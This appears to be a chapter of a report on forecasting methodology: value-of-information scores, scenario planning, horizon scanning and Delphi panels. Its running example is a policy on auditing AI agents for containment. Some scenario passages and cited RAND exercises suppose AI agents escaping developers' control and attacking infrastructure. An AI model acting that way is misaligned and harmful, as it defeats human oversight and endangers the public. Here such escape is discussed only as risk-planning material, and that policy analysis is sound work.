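In decision theory, "value of information" has an older and different meaning. *Reflections on information and information value* (Sheridan, 1995) contrasts Shannon's information, a reduction in uncertainty, with the information value that Ronald Howard described in 1966. Howard's measure is how much better someone can expect to do by acting with the information than without it, so an answer that would not change what they do has no value by this measure. Both meanings are in current use, and Jackson and Heath's software package *voi* calculates Howard's.

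The audit decision shows how far apart the two can be. Audits have to lower the probability of damage by more than two percentage points to be worth their $200 million cost. Suppose the advisers' forecasts are now 12% without audits and 8% with them, for an expected net benefit of $200 million, and would change as follows when the containment crux resolves:

- After a "yes", 34% without audits and 26% with them, a difference of eight points.
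- After a "no", 6.5% without audits and 3.5% with them, a difference of three points.

The government should require audits in both cases. For this decision the containment crux is worth nothing, despite scoring 14% of maximum VOI.

Another question is whether, by the end of September 2027, developers will have fixed at least half of the flaws that a small trial of the audits uncovers. The advisers think there is a 50% chance they will. If developers fix the flaws, the forecasts become 12% without audits and 5% with them. If they don't, audits barely work, and the forecasts become 12% and 11%.

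A "yes" would raise the net benefit of audits to $500 million. A "no" would mean that audits cost $100 million more than they save, so the government should drop them. If the government waits for the answer, it can expect to gain 0.5 × $500 million + 0.5 × $0 = $250 million, which is $50 million more than it would get by deciding now. Yet the answer would move the advisers' overall forecast only to 8.5% or 11.5%, if they keep assuming a 50% chance of audits. The trial question has a VOI of 0.002 bits, or 0.4% of the maximum.

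| | Percent of maximum VOI | Value for the audit decision |
|---|---|---|
| Containment crux | 14% | $0 |
| Trial question | 0.4% | $50 million |

An official with a single, well-defined decision should use Howard's measure. It requires a list of options and an estimate of what each would cost or save, which people often don't have. VOI requires only probabilities, and it makes sense when many people will use the forecasts for decisions nobody can list in advance. Nelson calls measures of this type "disinterested" and notes that other writers have compared them to the aims of pure science. But a high score on a question about how likely a disaster is does not mean the answer will help anyone prevent it.

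### What the scores depend on

All of these measures use people's conditional forecasts, and there is little evidence on how good such forecasts are. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often struggled at first to make them coherent. Some answers implied a higher probability for the crux and extinction both happening than for extinction overall.

Their survey collected p, q and p₁, so p₀ has to be calculated from the coherence condition. It rejected answers only when q·p₁ was larger than p, which catches impossible answers but not careless ones. For example, an adviser might put the risk at 10%, give a crux a 40% chance of a "yes", and say a "yes" would raise the risk to 24%. These answers pass the check, but they imply that a "no" would reduce the risk to 0.7%, which the adviser may never have considered and might not believe. The crux scores 25% of the maximum, and more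 than half of that score comes from the 0.7% forecast, which the adviser never gave.

*The promise of conditional forecasting* asks for all four numbers and allows them to be inconsistent. In its example, someone starts at 10%, thinks through a crux, and finds that their conditional forecasts imply 13%. The post counts this shift as information because it holds that a crux must be informative if considering it changes someone's mind. But this confuses the benefit of thinking about a question with the benefit of learning its answer. If the person gave 13% for both answers, learning the answer wouldn't change their forecast, yet the crux would still score 1.4% of the maximum, more than most of the questions McCaslin and colleagues surveyed. It would be better to let people revise their starting forecast to 13% before calculating anything.

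When probabilities are very small, the scores are very sensitive to the forecaster's answers. If the forecaster who put extinction at 0.1% had said that the event would raise the risk to 5% instead of 10%, the score would have fallen from 25% to about 10%. Few people can reliably tell those two forecasts apart. Two months earlier, the same person had answered after about a minute's thought, and those answers gave the same question a score of 1.8%.

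The other superforecasters' ratings were unstable too, at least on nearer events. McCaslin and colleagues compared the one-minute ratings with later ones that took about 20 minutes per question. The correlation was 0.03 for questions resolving by 2030. It was 0.99 for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but one person gave an extreme rating in both rounds, which probably accounts for much of that. People also had more time in the second round and the wording of some questions had changed, so the comparison doesn't measure reliability alone.

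Finally, people may not update as they said they would. Nelson mentions an old suggestion in psychology that people revise their beliefs less than the laws of probability require. For modest updates, VOI is roughly proportional to the square of their size, so even a moderate shortfall lowers it considerably. If the advisers moved only half as far as they had predicted, to 20% after a "yes" on the containment crux and 7.5% after a "no", the crux's VOI would fall from 14% of the maximum to under 4%. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check whether their forecasters update as predicted by surveying them again once the 2030 questions have resolved.

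## Deriving questions from scenarios

Forecasters can use value of information to rank questions, but somebody has to think of the questions first. One way is to write several scenarios and look for the events on which they differ. Questions found this way are a by-product of scenario planning. According to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), the French government, RAND and the US military began using the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s.

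In the standard version, a team works forward from the present to four contrasting futures. The steps below follow Wright and Goodwin's *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* and use the audit decision as the example.

### From a decision to four futures

The team starts from a focal issue, usually an organisation's survival but sometimes a single decision. Here the issue is whether to require the audits, and the ultimate question about $10 billion of damage by the end of 2035 comes from it.

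Next the team lists the drivers, which are the social, technological, economic, ecological and political forces that will shape the outcome. It separates the drivers whose course seems settled from those whose course is uncertain. It then draws arrows from causes to effects and groups the drivers into largely independent clusters. For the audits, the list might include how well containment works, who runs the most capable agents, how hard developers compete, and how many people can carry out an audit.

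The team can turn each driver into a question about its level at some date, such as how many qualified auditors there will be at the end of 2027, and each arrow into a pair of conditional forecasts. For an arrow from competition to weak containment, forecasters can estimate how likely the outside tester is to succeed if developers release new agents every month, and how likely if they release them twice a year. Settled drivers deserve questions too, because calling something settled amounts to forecasting it at nearly 100%, and the team may be wrong.

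The team then ranks the clusters by impact and by uncertainty, and picks the two that do best on both. This resembles a rough calculation of value of information. If q is the chance that a driver goes one way, and p₁ and p₀ are the forecasts on the ultimate question in the two cases, then for modest changes:

VOI is roughly proportional to q(1 − q) × (p₁ − p₀)²

The first part measures uncertainty and the second measures impact, which counts for more because it is squared. A driver with a 50% chance of going either way and an effect of 10 percentage points scores 0.25 × 10² = 25. A driver with only a 10% chance of going the unusual way and an effect of 20 points scores 0.09 × 20² = 36. A team looking for high uncertainty might well drop the second driver, even though it scores higher.

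Two outcomes for each of the two chosen drivers make a grid with four corners, and the team writes a story of how the present leads to each. Some teams also work out what competitors, regulators and customers would do as each story unfolds. Suppose the government's advisers choose how well containment works and who runs the most capable agents:

| | A few large developers run the most capable agents | Thousands of organisations run them from downloaded models |
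|---|---|---|
| **Containment keeps pace with agents' abilities** | Developers test their own agents every week and fix most holes before release. Small intrusions continue, but losses stay low. Auditors mostly find what developers already know. | The large developers keep their agents in, but many companies run downloaded models with no containment at all. Damage builds up through small incidents that no auditor of the large developers would see. |
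| **Containment falls behind** | Agents get better at escaping faster than developers get better at stopping them. In 2029 one of them leaves a developer's computers and shuts down a payment network. An audit could have found the hole. | Nobody can reliably contain a strong agent, and anybody can download one. Auditors find holes at the large developers, but most of the damage starts elsewhere. |

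Finally, the team tests its options against each story. The audits are clearly worth having only in the bottom left corner. In the right-hand column they are aimed at the wrong organisations. The advisers had missed this because both the containment crux and the question about the trial audits concern large developers. They also need a question about the second driver: will agents running on computers that the five largest developers do not control account for more than half of the intrusions by AI agents that the national cybersecurity agency records in the first half of 2027?

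The answers to this question and the containment crux together point to one of the four scenarios. Whether agents cause more intrusions in 2027 than in 2026 would be a poor signal, since a "yes" would fit all four.

The grid also shows a case that the ultimate question doesn't cover. If a criminal downloads a model and it does exactly what the criminal wants, the developer no longer controls it, but it isn't out of control, because the criminal controls it. The advisers would have to decide whether the damage it causes counts toward the $10 billion.

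A different pair of drivers would have produced four other stories and other questions. Wright and Goodwin consider this a weakness of the grid, along with participants' tendency to put forward economic factors and whatever is in the news. They add that a story built from causes can't include an event with no visible cause in the present, such as a meteor strike, and that if the team shares a mistaken view of how the world works, writing stories from it will strengthen the mistake. Planners try to counter this by inviting outsiders who disagree with the team.

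### Working backwards and playing roles

Wright and Goodwin's own remedy is to start from the outcomes and work back to their causes. The team writes down the best and worst results it thinks possible, then makes them more extreme and asks whether anything could bring them about. It repeats this until nobody can find a plausible route, and only then works back to the drivers responsible. People are bad at listing causes of something that hasn't happened, so it helps to assume that it has. In a 1989 study that Wright and Goodwin cite, making this assumption led people to think of more causes.

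The advisers could suppose that it is 2036 and that uncontrolled agents have done $200 billion of damage, 20 times the amount in the ultimate question. This might have happened because an agent got into the system that a software supplier uses to send updates to millions of computers. The advisers could then ask how many of the ten largest suppliers will let AI agents release updates without human approval by the end of 2027. A team that started from the present might never think of this question, because the approval of updates is a small detail in most accounts of the next few years.

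Another variant gives people roles in an unfolding crisis. Wright and Goodwin cite a 2002 study in which students acted out six real conflicts and reached resolutions that matched the actual ones well. The students could imagine the motives of the people on every side, which is harder when one side is an AI system.

### Exercises and scenarios about advanced AI

RAND has used role-play the most. In its Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours advising the US president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. Girven, who works on them, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

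*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario close to the worry behind the audits. It was run four times with 50 participants, including current and former officials. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second, a week later, participants learn that AI agents that no one controls carried it out. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND analysts picked out seven issues on which the participants' advice depended.

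The most important question was who had done it. If it was China, participants saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan. If it was a rogue agent, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not do both, so the answer would change what they did, which gives it value in Howard's sense.

The issue is not yet a forecasting question, and a question about a real attack of this kind might never resolve. The government could instead stage five simulated attacks, and forecasters could predict whether its analysts will identify the source of at least four within a week. The issue also matters for the advisers' ultimate question, because if investigators often can't tell whether an agent was acting on its own, nobody will be able to say whether the damage has reached $10 billion.

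Other items on the list are requests for research. Participants asked which infrastructure to unplug first and what goals a rogue agent might have if it refused to communicate, but no event will settle either question.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found a clearer crux in six runs of an exercise about a different crisis. In the scenario, China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Forecasters could help test part of that belief by answering the question, "After a company in one country passes a named test, how many months will it take the first company in the other country to pass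 it?"

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants in total, advice depended partly on whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. Both terms would have to be defined before anyone could forecast which is right.

These exercises show what people would want to know in a particular scenario. RAND chose the scenarios and offered the courses of action, so an issue could easily have come up because the scenario was built around it. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, for example, the designers withheld the attacker's identity and listed attribution among the decisions for the first turn.

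The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, came closer to writing forecasting questions. It thought two axes were too few for its *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* scenarios, which it prepared between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 factors that could change major decisions, kept nine that were fairly independent, and treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

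To do this, it had to define each factor. Some definitions are nearly ready for forecasters, such as the public release of the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, or a binding agreement by at least 20 countries, including the US and China, to restrict AI development. These still need a date and someone to judge the outcome. Other definitions are much further from ready. CFG defines "scalable alignment" as having a known method that robustly gives AI systems their developers' goals, even where people can no longer judge the systems' work. Experts could argue for years about whether such a method exists.

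The factors that CFG set aside may be more useful to forecasters than the ones it kept, because a crux should be an earlier event that changes the chance of a later one. The ten it dropped include a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a public backlash in which more than 70% of Americans, Europeans and Chinese want AI progress shut down. CFG dropped them because they mainly act through other factors. It reasoned, for instance, that a backlash would make an international agreement more likely.

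The combinations CFG discarded are also worth rechecking. CFG ruled out scenarios in which one developer is a year ahead of all others while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of China's, unless there is an international agreement. But both would be true if the developer in front were Chinese. CFG also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows, because it considered them less relevant to policy, not because it considered them unlikely. But an official deciding whether to restrict such models needs to know how likely those futures are.

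In 2024, people applying scenario planning to existential risk from AI debated whether scenarios built from expert forecasts could be more reliable than the forecasts themselves. One argument in favor was that experts often disagree about the facts but agree about what follows from them. Two people might disagree about whether today's language models can lead to AGI, yet agree that AGI could come within five to ten years if they can, and perhaps not until between 2040 and 2100 if they can't. Whether language models can lead to AGI is then a crux for both people. However, experts working with 14 variables would have to agree on how 91 pairs of them are related, and the debaters had no data on whether experts agree more on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones.

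Nobody seems to have checked how many of these questions forecasting platforms already had. Some of CFG's subjects, such as Taiwan, have been on those sites for years. RAND's issues about tracing an attack and shutting down only the dangerous machines seem less common there, but this is only an impression.

### What stories do to probabilities

The best-known evidence against scenarios comes from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins recounts it in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. When he put the question simply, their probabilities added up to 100%. When he asked for the probability of each of several more specific paths, which combined election results, the referendum, economic downturns and degrees of ill feeling, the total averaged 158%.

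The total was highest, at 209%, among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds fairly easily. In his other tests, foxes had forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. The economist Bryan Caplan writes on Econlib (2006) that the exercise also made people raise their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. According to LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect grew as the stories became more detailed, and it was stronger for stories of change than for stories in which things stayed the same.

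Two habits probably contribute. When each event in a story causes the next, people find the story easy to imagine and take that as a sign that it is likely. But a story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only a 33% chance of coming true in full. People also give every listed possibility some weight, so splitting one outcome into many versions increases its total probability. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, professional analysts made this second mistake too. Researchers reduced the analysts' average error by 61% by first making their probabilities consistent and then processing them further.

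Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't always restore the accuracy lost by considering scenarios. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada holds together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. After going through the ways it could break up, the expert gives them 78% in total but keeps the 80%, so the sum is 158%. Scaling everything down to 100% leaves a 49% chance of a break-up. Since Canada held together, the expert's Brier score would worsen from 0.08 to 0.49. Tetlock similarly found that after adjusting their totals, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

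This matters for choosing questions because value of information depends on the probability of the crux. The advisers gave a single $5 billion incident by September 2027 a 1% chance. If a vivid story about such an incident raised their estimate to 5%, with their other answers unchanged, the question's score would rise from 5.5% to 30% of the maximum, overtaking the containment crux at 14%. So it is safer to take the questions from the people who write the scenarios and the probabilities from people who haven't read the scenarios.

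The Good Judgment Project's results look more favourable at first. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of scenario training, the same amount of training in probability, or none. Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. The first year's Brier scores, averaged here across people who worked alone, people who worked alone but saw others' forecasts, and people in teams, were:

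| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of a question | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Nearly all of the gain from scenario training came in the first week, when the least news was available. These raw averages are only a rough guide, because people chose which questions to answer. Collins's *Better forecasting* summarises a later paper that put the gain at about 10% for both kinds of training, so probability training may not have been better after all.

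The experiment doesn't contradict Tetlock's earlier finding, because the training warned people against the mistakes he had found. It taught them to imagine more possibilities without overpredicting change or giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The experiment shows that people can use scenarios without losing accuracy if they are taught the pitfalls. But it tested how well people answered questions that others had written, so it provides little evidence about whether scenarios help anyone find good questions.

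### The reply that scenarios are for learning

Many practitioners think this evidence is irrelevant to the purpose of scenarios. Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Chermack and colleagues likewise argue that scenarios are meant to help an organisation question its assumptions and choose flexible strategies, not to predict.

The reply is partly fair, because Tetlock made his experts put a probability on every branch and planners usually don't ask for any. But people still form a view of what is likely without the numbers, and they act on it when they decide what to fund. If a story about a payment network persuades a minister to spend $200 million on audits, it has influenced the decision as a forecast would, though nobody will ever score it for accuracy.

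Whether people learn from scenarios can also be tested, but so far there is little evidence of the right kind. *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases* (Crawford, 2021) found little robust research on whether scenario planning works, despite its wide use. In Crawford's own experiments, even very small changes to the information people received could bias their thinking about scenarios. The 2026 review, which Crawford co-wrote, is much more positive. It cites studies in which scenario planning led to more flexible strategies and greater trust among participants. But a flexible strategy can still be a bad one, and according to the review there is no standard, objective way to judge the quality of scenarios. One of the articles it introduces studied 24 large Australian companies and found that many treated their climate scenarios as a box-ticking exercise.

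Some of the better evidence for learning comes from Tetlock's book. People tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. LeCompte reports that scenario exercises about actual past conditions partly corrected those memories. But when people imagined alternative histories in the exercises, the probabilities they gave again added up to well over 100%.

The review's most interesting case is NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs much of the agency's human spaceflight. In 2005 a new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team of unconventional thinkers wrote three scenarios that accounted for emerging private and foreign space programmes. The centre's leaders rejected them at a retreat in 2006, many because they thought private human spaceflight was unrealistic. The review credits the discussions with later partnerships and a broader role for the centre. However,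 the account comes from someone who had worked at NASA for more than 30 years, and nobody can know what the centre would have done without the scenarios.

In 2020, SpaceX carried two NASA astronauts into orbit. The leaders of 2006 would presumably have given that a very low probability, and the scenarios didn't change their minds. But the scenarios had raised the question, and updating a forecast on it every year could have shown the leaders when to reconsider. The practitioners' reply is therefore stronger for finding questions than for planning, because a story can be improbable, or wrong in most of its details, and still contain an event worth watching.

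A fairly simple experiment, which nobody appears to have run, could test whether scenarios produce better questions than simpler methods do. Researchers could give one group a day to write scenarios and derive questions from them, and another group a day to list questions directly. Forecasters who had seen neither the scenarios nor the source of each question would then rate all the questions by value of information.

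## Finding overlooked questions by horizon scanning

A team that writes scenarios can use only the developments its members think of. Horizon scanners ask many people outside the team what they have noticed, then decide which answers deserve attention. This gives question-writers a list of subjects that may not have a forecasting question yet.

### Why Singapore added scanning to its scenarios

*Thinking about the Future* (Tan and Hoo, 2008) collects accounts of why Singapore's government started horizon scanning in addition to scenario planning, which it had used for about 15 years by 2008. The Asian financial crisis of 1997, the September 11 attacks of 2001 and the SARS epidemic of 2003 had all surprised the government, and its scenarios had not helped it anticipate the last two. Officials also worried that people who rely too much on scenarios come to expect events to follow them.

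Peter Ho, then the senior civil servant in the defence ministry, came to think that scenarios extend the known present in a straight line and work badly when many causes interact. SARS persuaded him that Singapore should start scanning. He also drew on the experience of Britain, which had started scanning after mad cow disease, floods and a transport strike. The formal project began in mid-2005, amid general scepticism. It combined software for finding patterns in large amounts of information with an effort to get ministries to share what they knew.

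Neither Ho nor the book's preface gives an example of a shock that scanning caught, which isn't surprising because the programme was only about three years old. Still, Singapore's experience is better evidence that scenario planning has a gap than that scanning can fill it. Ho was impressed by one developer's claim that his software would have identified all but one of the September 11 hijackers, but the developer made the claim after the attacks, when everybody knew which names to look for.

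### How a scan works

The conservation scientist William Sutherland has led a scan of threats and opportunities for wildlife every year since 2009. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the 17th scan, which involved 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers.

| Step | What happened | Issues left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Participants consulted about 700 people and submitted two to five issues each | 96 |
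| Screening | Organisers removed six issues about current funding changes and merged duplicates | 88 |
| First scoring | Participants confidentially scored each issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact over the next five to ten years | 35 |
| Discussion and rescoring | Participants debated each issue at a workshop and scored it again | 15 |

Several steps make the scores more reliable. Participants received the list in one of three orders, so that tiredness wouldn't always count against the same issues. The organisers turned each person's scores into ranks, so that someone who used the whole scale wouldn't have more influence than someone who scored everything between 400 and 600. Before the workshop, each participant looked into four or five issues that other people had submitted. The final list contains the 15 issues with the best median ranks.

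The organisers also checked how many participants had already heard of each issue, and treated an issue as too well known if more than 55% had. This check is the main difference between horizon scanning and a vote on what matters most. Cuts to conservation funding didn't qualify, however serious, because they were already happening and widely discussed.

One issue on the list was the effect of weight-loss drugs on land use. People who take the drugs eat less beef, so if enough people keep taking them, farmers may need less pasture. Nobody has documented such a change yet. It is easy to derive a forecasting question from this subject, such as whether Americans will eat at least 5% less beef per person in 2030 than in 2025.

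The advisers in the audit example could run a small scan. Suppose 20 of them ask engineers, police officers, hospital managers and others what they have noticed about AI agents. One adviser, who used to work in insurance, hears that a few insurers have stopped covering damage caused by agents. Insurers see claims before the public does, so this could be an early sign of losses. The advisers might then ask whether at least three of the ten largest cyber insurers will exclude such damage from their standard policies by the end of September 2027.

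A new question can still be uninformative. Suppose most of the advisers give the exclusions a 30% chance and say that a "yes" would raise their forecast of $10 billion in damage from 10% to 16%. The question then scores about 2.5% of maximum VOI, compared with 14% for the containment crux, which they already had.

*The Futures Toolkit*, a guide for officials from the British Government Office for Science, groups horizon scanning with the Delphi method and driver mapping as ways to find out what is changing. The office often helps departments turn what a scan has found into scenarios, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts*. Question-writers can also build scenarios first, or they can write a question directly from an item. Writing the question directly is quicker, but a scenario can show how the item would affect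 the decision.

### The Delphi method

Sutherland and colleagues call their procedure a modified Delphi method. In the usual version, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers send back a summary of the group's answers, such as the median and the spread, often with people's reasons. The experts then answer again, for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague and to change one's mind without embarrassment. The conservation scan modifies this method by having participants argue face to face, though they still score in private.

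RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). *Policy Delphi and People's Congress* (Aberia, 2020) quotes a definition in which the method's original purpose was to forecast how technology would affect warfare, and its goal is to narrow the range of answers toward consensus. That goal makes sense for estimating a quantity but is less suitable for finding neglected questions, because an expert may abandon an unusual idea after seeing that nobody else shares it.

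Like Delphi studies, forecasting tournaments and websites collect many people's judgments. But according to *Modernizing defense through crowdsourcing*, Delphi organisers usually consult a narrower group and put less emphasis on measuring and rewarding each person's accuracy.

### RAND's comparison of Delphi and a crowd

RAND recently tried both methods on China's efforts to build its own lithography machines. These machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and US export controls restrict their sale to China. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China’s lithography leap*, the RAND fellow Ying Yi Dang describes starting from a broad question about the effects of the export controls and narrowing it to two that can resolve:

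- Before 2026, will a Chinese organisation produce immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that can process at least 140 wafers an hour?
- Before 2030, will one produce or sell extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, a more advanced type, that can process at least 90 wafers an hour?

The crowd was made up of users of RAND's forecasting website, who could answer from October 22 to November 30, 2024. Their final forecast on the first question was 37% (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines*, 2024). The other group was an expert workshop that used the Delphi method.

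RAND published the comparison in May 2026 as *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap*. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), the two groups named similar influences on China's progress, and the Delphi group was slightly more accurate.

The difference in accuracy means little because it rests on only one result so far, as the second question is about 2030. RANE's *China mass production of immersion DUV lithography machines begins* (2026) cites a July 2026 news report that Chinese manufacturers had begun production and planned to ship about five machines that year. The answer to the first question was therefore apparently "no", which gives the crowd's 37% forecast a Brier score of 2 × 0.37² = 0.27. Any lower forecast would have done better, and one of 30%, for example, would have scored 0.18. If the manufacturers had been a year faster, the 30% forecast would have scored 0.98 and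 the crowd's 0.79, so the crowd would have done better.

The crowd also lacked one of its usual advantages. RAND didn't score either question, so forecasters had no record to protect.

The similarity of the influences is more interesting for anyone looking for questions, because it suggests that organisers who want a list of considerations could use whichever method is cheaper. But RAND gave both groups the questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether either group would have thought to ask them.

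These may also not have been the best questions about lithography. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* calls the crowd's forecasts useful but sensitive to wording. It argues that large-scale commercial chipmaking is the milestone that matters. Its simple models, based on how long the Dutch company ASML took, put that milestone in the mid-2030s for DUV machines good enough to make China's most advanced current chips. If RAND's deadline had been a year later, five sufficiently fast machines might have been enough for a "yes" nearly a decade before that milestone.

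### What scans have caught

Every year Sutherland and colleagues review issues from the scan of ten years earlier. The latest review covers six issues from 2016, including artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people. In 2016 they asked whether anyone was considering its effects on the environment, and they now describe its development as rapid.

It was a good subject to pick in 2016. But the developments they cite are AI that identifies species, analyses sounds and images and makes maps, along with a risk that conservation money will go to large organisations that can work remotely. None of these requires superintelligence, and the original issue was so broad that almost any progress in AI would have seemed to confirm it. A forecasting question written in 2016 would have been a stricter test, for example whether software would identify birds from sound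 recordings as accurately as experts by the end of 2025.

Three of the 15 issues for 2026 also involve AI: small models that run on cheap sensors, chips that compute with light, and detailed computer simulations of real systems. None is about AI agents acting outside anyone's control or AI taking over scientific research. Participants may have thought both topics too familiar, or seen little connection with conservation, so the omission isn't clearly a mistake. A scan for questions about advanced AI would need participants who work on AI and its security, and people in the industries and public services that AI could disrupt.

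Six examples don't give a hit rate. Sutherland and colleagues don't count the issues from 2016 that never became important or the important developments that the scan missed. Counting the failed issues would require a rule, written in advance, for deciding whether an issue has become important. To find the missed developments, people who haven't seen the old list would need to write down what turned out to matter.

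Organisers should also keep the issues that participants rejected, of which the 2026 scan has more than 70, to compare them later with the chosen ones. Suppose that by 2036, 40% of the 15 chosen issues have become important, and so have 40% of the rejected ones. The scoring and the workshop would then have been no better than choosing issues at random, even though six hits out of 15 might look impressive in a review.

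Warnings that work are harder to count. The 2016 scan included the danger of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. An international agreement banning it for at least 16 years took effect in 2021, so the harm didn't occur. Sutherland and colleagues say they can't determine whether listing an issue affects what happens to it. Forecasting questions would have solved part of the problem. People could have forecast in 2016 whether such an agreement would take effect by 2025 and been scored on the result. They could also have forecast how much unregulated fishing there would be without an agreement, but nobody could have scored that forecast once the agreement existed.

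Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) defends the scans as a way to prepare for the future rather than predict it accurately. Scenario planners say much the same about scenarios, but officials still need to know whether the issues on a shortlist matter more often than those left off.

### Voting on research questions

In a related exercise, experts submit research questions, vote on them and keep a fixed number. Conservation scientists compiled a list of 100 such questions in 2008. Jucker, Wintle and colleagues later re-examined it in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, using a questionnaire to measure how relevant people thought each question was and a count of review articles to estimate how much research each one had received.

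Some questions that people considered highly relevant had received little attention, especially those on fresh water, the role of social structures and the effects of conservation measures. Putting a question on a priority list evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone will work on it.

Comparing a topic's relevance with the effort spent on it measures neglect more directly than asking people whether they have heard of it. Researchers could do the same for AI by asking experts to rate the relevance of topics and counting the existing forecasting questions on each one, which would show what forecasting platforms are missing. Most of the research questions would have to be turned into questions with measurable outcomes before anyone could forecast them.

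### Open questions in an expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gets questions from experts more quickly. It surveys more than 300 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public, about once a month. Some surveys include an open question, such as which cognitive limits AI has. The organisers list the most common answers and use them to write a forecasting question, with resolution criteria, for the next survey. For instance, if many experts wrote that AI can't learn from experience on the job, the organisers could ask in the next survey when an AI system will first reach a certain score on a test of that ability.

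This keeps the questions close to what experts are thinking about, but the most common answers are the least neglected. If half the panel mentions a limit, researchers are probably already working on it, and forecasting platforms may well have questions about it.

A panel of this size should be good at collecting rarer ideas. Suppose only 1% of experts would think of a certain limit. If 300 of them answer independently, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. On average, three people will mention it. The organisers receive the idea but lose it when they count the answers.

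When many experts independently name the same limit, that is some evidence that the limit is real, and many rare answers are rare because they are wrong. So using only the unusual answers would be a mistake. The organisers could write most of the next survey's questions from common answers and one or two from answers that only a few people gave, then compare how informative the two kinds of question turn out to be.

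The explanations that people write for their forecasts are another source of rare ideas for the panel, and they came to 1.7 million words in the first three surveys. One reader suggested that the organisers also end each survey with an optional question asking for any other considerations. The reader argued that experts aren't used to thinking in terms of cruxes, so they may not realise which of their thoughts would make a good one.

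### Keeping a minority's item alive

Scans that rank items by their median have a similar problem. Suppose 26 people rank 35 issues. Twelve of them put the same issue first, and the other 14 put it 30th. Its median rank is 30, so it has almost no chance of making a list of 15. An issue that all 26 people rank 12th would probably make the list, although nobody ranked it in the top ten.

Before the workshop, Sutherland and colleagues let any participant argue for keeping an issue that had ranked too low or that too many people knew about. Participants kept one issue this way in the 2026 scan. The rule gives a minority a chance to explain its view, but the issue still has to pass the final vote, which again uses the median.

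With forecasting questions, organisers can ask each person how much the answer would change their mind. Most of the audit advisers thought that a "yes" on the insurance question would raise their estimate of the risk from 10% to 16%. Suppose the former insurer agrees that the exclusions have a 30% chance of happening, but a "yes" would raise her estimate of the risk to 30%, because she knows that insurers rarely give up a profitable product without seeing large claims. For her, the question scores about 27% of maximum VOI, nearly twice the containment crux's score for the group. If the question scores 2.5% for each of the other 19 advisers, the median is 2.5% and the average is under 4%, so it would fail on either measure.

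The advisers could agree to hold a second round for any question that at least one of them scores above 20%. That adviser would explain her score, and everyone would rate the question again. Even if she doesn't convince the others, they may want to keep the question, since she could be the only one who understands the insurance market.

High scores from one person need some caution, because the ratings that McCaslin and colleagues collected changed a great deal when people spent longer on them. The advisers could ask the person to rate the question again a week later, without looking at their first answers. They could also limit each person to one rescued question per scan, so that nobody can fill the list with favourites, and record which questions were rescued. After the questions resolve, the advisers can compare how much the rescued questions changed their forecasts with how much the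 other questions did.

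## Interviewing experts for early indicators

Horizon scanners ask people what they have noticed, and someone else then works out whether it should change a forecast. An interviewer can instead ask experts directly what could happen in the next few years that would most change their estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, asked people who work on AI this question from May 2022 to October 2023. McCaslin and colleagues compared the forecasting questions that came from these interviews with popular ones from forecasting websites. This seems to be the most direct test so far of whether a method of finding questions works.

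### What a conditional tree is

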